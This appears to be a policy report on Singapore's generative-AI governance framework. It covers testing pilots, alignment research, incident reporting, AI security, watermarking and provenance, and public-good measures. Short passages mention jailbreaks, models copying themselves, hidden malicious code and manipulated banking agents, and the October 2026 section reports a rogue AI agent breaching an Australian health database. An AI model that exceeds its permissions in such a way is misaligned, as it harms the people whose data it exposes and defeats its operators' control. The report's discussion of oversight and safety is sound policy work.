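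Singapore has since tried external testing. In February 2025 IMDA and the Foundation began the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. In May they reported that much of the difficulty came before the testing. Deployers and testers had to decide what mattered for a particular use, and they seldom had suitable test data. Checking only the final answer could also miss the source of a fault, so IMDA and the Foundation recommended testing intermediate steps. For the bank, this would mean checking whether the software had found the right schedule of charges before judging what the model wrote. Many testers used another language model to grade the answers, which saves labour but needs human checks.

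The pilot is more useful for learning how to test applications than for estimating how often they fail, because the participants were volunteers with an interest in testing. IMDA and the Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025.

In late 2024 IMDA also ran a red-teaming challenge in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four models, in English and in regional languages. They found biased answers in both, so a model that passes an English safety test can still fail users in the region. Singapore is working with Google and the benchmarking group MLCommons on safety benchmarks for several languages and types of media, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Google expand partnership on frontier AI deployment*.

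On 14 October 2026, IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms and a testing guide for agentic systems, as AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported. Accreditation can assure the bank that a tester is competent and independent, but it cannot make up for weak tests. In February, MDDI had said that the tests were still developing.

### Safety and alignment research

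The eighth dimension covers research, which better tests depend on. IMDA and the Foundation divide the field in two, following a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues. One part, "forward alignment", means training models to better reflect human intentions and values. One method, used in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, replaces much of the human feedback described above with feedback from an AI that judges answers by principles people have written. This lets developers collect far more feedback and may help people supervise models too advanced for them to check answer by answer. IMDA and the Foundation say the method has drawbacks of its own. An obvious one is that the AI judge can have blind spots, which training then passes on to the new model.

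"Backward alignment" means checking a model after training. Researchers test whether the model has abilities that nobody deliberately built in, such as copying itself to other machines or planning over long periods. They also use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to find where a bad behaviour comes from. If it worked reliably, it would address a basic weakness of benchmarks, which measure only how a model does on the questions asked.

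IMDA and the Foundation observe that AI companies do most alignment research. They welcome national safety institutes as a counterweight and want them to map the research together, agree on priorities and share scarce talent. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, opened in June 2022 with S$50 million from IMDA and the National Research Foundation. The government designated it as Singapore's AI Safety Institute in May 2024.

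The institute has led the kind of joint work the framework calls for. In one exercise, Singapore and partners including Japan, France, Kenya and South Korea tested two models in ten languages for faults such as leaks of private data and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English.

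Singapore also hosted the meeting that produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including China and the United States, met in April 2025, and the organisers published the document in May. It divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. The third category includes monitoring deployed systems and being able to intervene, which the 2024 framework leaves out because its two research areas end with evaluation. The organisers argued that even rivals gain from sharing some safety research, because an accident at one developer can hurt them all. The document provides no funding and sets no deadlines, so its value depends on what funders do with it.

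Cooperation with companies has also grown. On 12 June 2026, IMDA and Microsoft signed a memorandum on joint research, information sharing and a policy framework for trusted access to frontier models, according to Malay Mail (2026). TechNode Global reported that the research will cover AI agents and model evaluation, including in several languages, and that the safety institute will help explore the access framework. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, placed the agreement in the context of global concern about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software vulnerabilities and write attacks that exploit them. Governments would struggle to prepare for such a model if they saw it only after release.

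Anthropic signed its own memorandum with MDDI on 14 October. It pledged technical exchanges with the government to evaluate its models for safety and security (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). These exchanges are useful, but weaker than a legal right to test models before release, which Singapore does not have. Its researchers therefore still depend on developers for access to the most capable models.

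## Incidents, security, content provenance and public good

Even a well-tested model will give some users wrong answers, and some people will try to break or misuse it. The fourth, sixth and seventh dimensions deal with AI already in use, and the ninth with spreading its benefits.

### Reporting a weakness before it does harm

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation distinguish two kinds of reporting, both already used in cybersecurity. The first, vulnerability reporting, starts before anyone has been hurt. Software firms encourage outside researchers, known as white hats, to look for flaws in their products and report them privately, and some pay a reward for each flaw. The firm then has a set time, typically 90 days, to repair the flaw before publishing it and crediting the researcher. It may also add the flaw to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list managed by the MITRE Corporation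 that security teams around the world check for problems in their own software.

IMDA and the Foundation want AI developers to open similar channels for reporting safety flaws, and to monitor their systems to catch malfunctions before users do. If a researcher could have warned the bank that its chatbot was inventing exemptions from charges, the bank could have corrected the chatbot before the customer lost S$8,000.

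A fault in the model itself is harder to repair. A software patch usually changes a few lines of code, whereas a developer that retrains a model to stop one behaviour can't be sure that the behaviour has gone or that nothing else has changed. The developer of an open-weights model can release a corrected version but cannot make the bank install it, and publishing the flaw then helps anyone who wants to exploit the old copies. IMDA and the Foundation recommend a window for assessing, fixing and publishing AI flaws, but they do not discuss whether 90 days would suit these cases.

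### Reporting an incident afterwards

After harm occurs, a firm needs an internal process that quickly alerts the people who can fix the fault. It may also have to tell the government and the public, depending on how bad the effects were and how large a part AI played. IMDA and the Foundation say it is key to define "severe AI incidents" or otherwise set a threshold for formal reports. They cite OECD work on common definitions but do not propose a threshold.

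Setting the reporting threshold is difficult because a low one would give officials too many trivial reports, while a high one could hide a pattern. Few people would want the bank to report a single S$8,000 loss to the government. But if the same fault misled a thousand customers, the losses would total S$8 million, and each would still fall below a threshold applied to individual losses. A threshold based on total losses would catch this, but the bank might not know the total until it had investigated.

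IMDA and the Foundation suggest that firms also report to an AI equivalent of the Information Sharing and Analysis Centres used in cybersecurity. These are trusted bodies through which organisations exchange warnings and good practice. Such a centre could help with the threshold problem, since it might recognise a shared fault in ten complaints that ten banks had each dismissed as a one-off. The framework does not specify who would run or pay for the centre. It also leaves open whether a regulator could use a firm's report against that firm, which will affect how much firms are willing to share.

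### The EU's 15-day rule

IMDA and the Foundation cite the EU AI Act as a legal model. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it happened, within 15 days of learning about it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

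CCIA asked IMDA to remove this example. It argued that nobody can investigate an incident properly in 15 days, and that a rigid deadline would make the reports worse. Some of the deadlines are shorter. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the current text of the rule, allows 10 days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But it lets a provider send an incomplete report first and a complete one later, and it places the duty to investigate after the report. The 15-day limit applies to notification; CCIA's objection would be strong if it applied to the investigation. A provider still has to judge early whether its system was a likely cause, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

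CCIA also objected that the Act was untested. It expected about two years to pass before firms had to comply, and one or two more before anyone could tell whether the threshold worked. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, does not list the reporting article among the postponed provisions. It does list the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply, which is later than CCIA expected. The Commission also had not published its final guidance on the duty when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) appeared.

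The final framework kept the example and called it "one reference point". This is defensible because a government drafting its own definition of a serious incident can learn from the EU's wording before there is evidence of how well it works.

### Does Singapore have a reporting scheme?

Singapore has no general scheme for reporting AI incidents, but other laws cover some of them. For example, a firm must tell the privacy regulator about a data breach likely to cause significant harm, whether or not AI was involved. No comparable duty applies when a chatbot misstates a charge.

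In October 2026, after a rogue OpenAI agent breached an Australian health database, Senior Minister K. Shanmugam said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies for full and immediate transparency (Chee, 2026, *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*). He wanted governments to get details in real time. A week earlier, CNA had reported that no Singapore government agency was known to have suffered a cyber attack by an unsupervised AI agent.

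On 28 October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. He argued that lessons from serious incidents should be shared beyond one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The pilot would cover near misses as well as failures, and start with shared incident categories and a secure way to report incidents. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that Finland and Norway promised expert talks but set no timetable.

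The pilot would extend the idea of an information-sharing centre across borders, and its shared categories could supply some of the definitions missing from the framework. But it would be voluntary, and governments now get most of their safety information about the most advanced models from the developers. Developers have the strongest reason to withhold their most embarrassing incidents, which are often the ones other countries most need to know about.

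### Security: old risks and new ones

The bank's chatbot runs on ordinary software and shares its weaknesses, such as a flaw in a supplier's component or a password lost by an employee. IMDA and the Foundation recommend existing methods for these weaknesses and treat attacks on the model itself as a newer problem. Their starting point for both is security by design, which means considering security at every stage of a system's life instead of adding it at the end.

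Generative AI strains this approach in two ways. First, users can type anything. Firewalls and tools that prevent data leaks typically restrict how machines communicate and match traffic against filters written in advance. They work poorly on long, open-ended conversations, and worse when a model also accepts images, video and audio. A bank can make an online form reject letters in the account number box, but it can't write a similar rule for every sentence a customer might send its chatbot.

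The other difficulty is that a model's output varies. Ordinary software usually gives the same result for the same input, but a chatbot may refuse an improper request nine times and comply on the tenth. The bank therefore has to test repeatedly and decide what failure rate it can accept.

IMDA and the Foundation propose two kinds of new tool. Firms would adapt input filters, already a common safety measure, to the risks of their own field. Forensic tools would help investigators find malicious code hidden inside a model. Finding such code matters especially to a bank that has downloaded its model. IMDA and the Foundation also recommend ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of known threats to machine-learning systems, which describes attackers' tactics and includes case studies. Developers can use it to decide which threats to prepare for.

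These suggestions take up one page, but the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) has since published much more detail. Its October 2024 guidelines cover an AI system's life from planning to disposal, according to CSA's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). Disposal is easy to overlook, but when the bank retires its chatbot, copies of a model trained on customers' calls may remain on its servers. A companion guide lists practical measures and draws on ATLAS among other sources, as Global Compliance News (2024) noted of the consultation draft. The guidelines focus on cybersecurity rather than fairness or transparency.

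CSA released an addendum on AI agents on 17 June 2026. An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it has access to tools and data. For example, if the bank let its chatbot cash in investments, an attacker who manipulated it could make it move money as well as give false answers. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) advises owners to map each step of an agent's work and look for points where an attacker could interfere. Its examples include coding assistants, fraud detection and the automated sign-up of new clients. The measures are voluntary (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

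### How watermarks and signed histories work

The seventh dimension covers material that can deceive people even if nobody has attacked a system. For example, if a video appears online in which the bank's chief executive promises to refund all early-withdrawal charges, customers need a way to find out whether it is real. IMDA and the Foundation describe two techniques that could help.

A digital watermark is a hidden signal in the content. When an AI tool makes an image, an algorithm adds a faint pattern, for example by changing the brightness of many pixels by amounts too small to see. A second algorithm can later check a copy for that pattern. Google DeepMind's SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature are examples. At the time of the framework, these systems had no common standard, so only the company that had embedded a watermark could read it. A match is good evidence that a particular company's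 tool was involved, but the lack of a match is weak evidence of anything, because the image may come from another company's tool or the watermark may have been damaged.

The other technique, cryptographic provenance, attaches a signed history to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose backers include Adobe and Microsoft, is developing an open standard for it. In outline, it works like this:

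1. The camera or AI tool writes a record of how it made the file.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. It signs the record and fingerprint with a secret key.
4. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed record of each change and links it to the earlier ones.
5. A viewer's software uses a matching public key to check the signatures, then recalculates the fingerprint and compares the two.

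If someone alters the video without adding a valid record, the fingerprints no longer match. The bank could sign its genuine videos this way, and customers could check them. A valid signature shows who vouched for a video and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the events in it happened.

### Limits, publishers and the case against marking text

IMDA and the Foundation acknowledge several weaknesses in these techniques. Not every tool for making, editing or displaying content will support them soon. Online tools can remove provenance information, and some platforms remove it when users upload files. Few consumers understand the labels. Malicious users will find ways around the techniques, or use them to make a fake look authentic. IMDA and the Foundation conclude that the technology will probably need enforcement, but they do not describe what kind.

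IMDA and the Foundation give publishers a large role because most people see digital content through social media, browsers and news outlets. The video's signed history is of little use to the bank's customers if the platform discards or hides it. Publishers would help embed the information and display it simply. IMDA and the Foundation also want standard labels for different kinds of edit, because retouching one corner of a photo differs from inventing a scene.

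CCIA supported labels for realistic audio, photos and video but opposed marking text. It argued that many people use AI for a first draft and then rewrite it, so a permanent watermark could make a mostly human text look machine-made, and that text watermarks are easy to remove. The first argument also applies to lightly edited photos, but labels that distinguish kinds of edit could address it there. The second is harder to answer, because rewording a passage can destroy a watermark that depends on word choice. The final framework comes close to CCIA's position. It treats labelling as mainly for images, video and audio, and notes that methods for text are maturing.

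The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers to mark synthetic text as well as audio, images and video. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Experience in the EU should soon show whether CCIA was right about text.

### Singapore's answer on mandatory watermarks, and its deepfake laws

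In February 2026, shortly after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok, the MP Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would make content filters and watermarks mandatory for high-risk AI tools. He also asked about auditing models against the framework. MDDI answered both questions on 25 February, saying that technical solutions, like testing standards, were still developing and that it would update its policies as they matured. It did not announce a mandate or an audit programme.

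The reasoning is stronger for watermarks than for filters. A mandatory watermark that users can remove, or that only one company can read, may give people false confidence. But a filter that blocks most requests for sexual images of real people is useful even if some get through.

Singapore has been more willing to legislate against harmful content. The election law that MDDI cited in July is the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, which Parliament passed in October 2024. It covers only candidates, so it would not apply to the fake video of the bank's chief executive. If fraudsters used that video in a scam, the police could act under the Online Criminal Harms Act, which MDDI cites as a way to disrupt scams that use AI. MDDI's February answer cited existing codes of practice and the then upcoming Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act for people harmed online.

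These laws do not depend on watermarks, because investigators can establish that a candidate never made a speech without knowing which tool produced the recording. But the laws mostly take effect once someone has made or published the material. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has intervened earlier by banning AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent. According to Cuatrecasas, the ban covers providers who intend that use and those who could reasonably foresee it but did not take adequate technical precautions. This makes some filtering a legal duty in the EU, which is part of what Cai had asked about.

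### AI for public good

The ninth dimension asks who benefits from AI and what it costs society. IMDA and the Foundation recommend action in four areas.

- **Access:** Companies should design products for people who don't understand the technology. Governments should help teach the public to use chatbots safely, to recognise deepfakes and to avoid treating software as a person. Small firms should get support to adopt AI.
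- **Public services:** Governments should coordinate computing power and share data responsibly between agencies, while developers help them find uses in places such as schools and hospitals.
- **Workforce:** Employers, governments and educational institutions should redesign jobs and train workers, in critical thinking and creativity as well as in AI tools.
- **Sustainability:** Developers and equipment makers should measure AI's carbon footprint and use efficient hardware, and data centres should move to cleaner energy.

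Companies have work to do in each area, especially the last, but much of the list needs public programmes and money. A bank has its own reasons to secure its chatbot and train its staff, but little reason to pay for digital literacy classes for people who bank elsewhere or for computing power for hospitals. IMDA and the Foundation set no budgets or targets for any of this, so readers cannot tell from the framework how much a government should spend or when it has done enough.

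Singapore has since set targets of helping 10,000 enterprises adopt AI and improving the AI skills of 100,000 workers through its National AI Impact Programme, according to Petir's *Trust and safety for Singaporeans in the age of generative AI* (2026), an article in the ruling party's magazine. For 2027 and 2028, the government will also let businesses deduct 400% of up to S$50,000 of qualifying AI spending a year from their taxable income, according to Mondaq (2026). At Singapore's 17% corporate tax rate, a profitable firm that spends the full S$50,000 could save up to S$34,000 in tax, compared with S$8,500 under an ordinary deduction. A new firm with no profits would gain much less.

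The one clear measured change is that the share of small and medium-sized enterprises using AI rose from 4.2% to 14.5% in a year, according to IMDA figures in Digital Watch's *Singapore launches new AI, cybersecurity and quantum-readiness programmes* (2026). The increase took place during 2024, before the 2026 programmes began and while cheap chatbots were spreading everywhere, so it is hard to know how much of it was due to government support. The figure also measures only whether firms use AI, so a firm that replaced its bookkeeper with a chatbot counts the same as one that trained its bookkeeper to use it.
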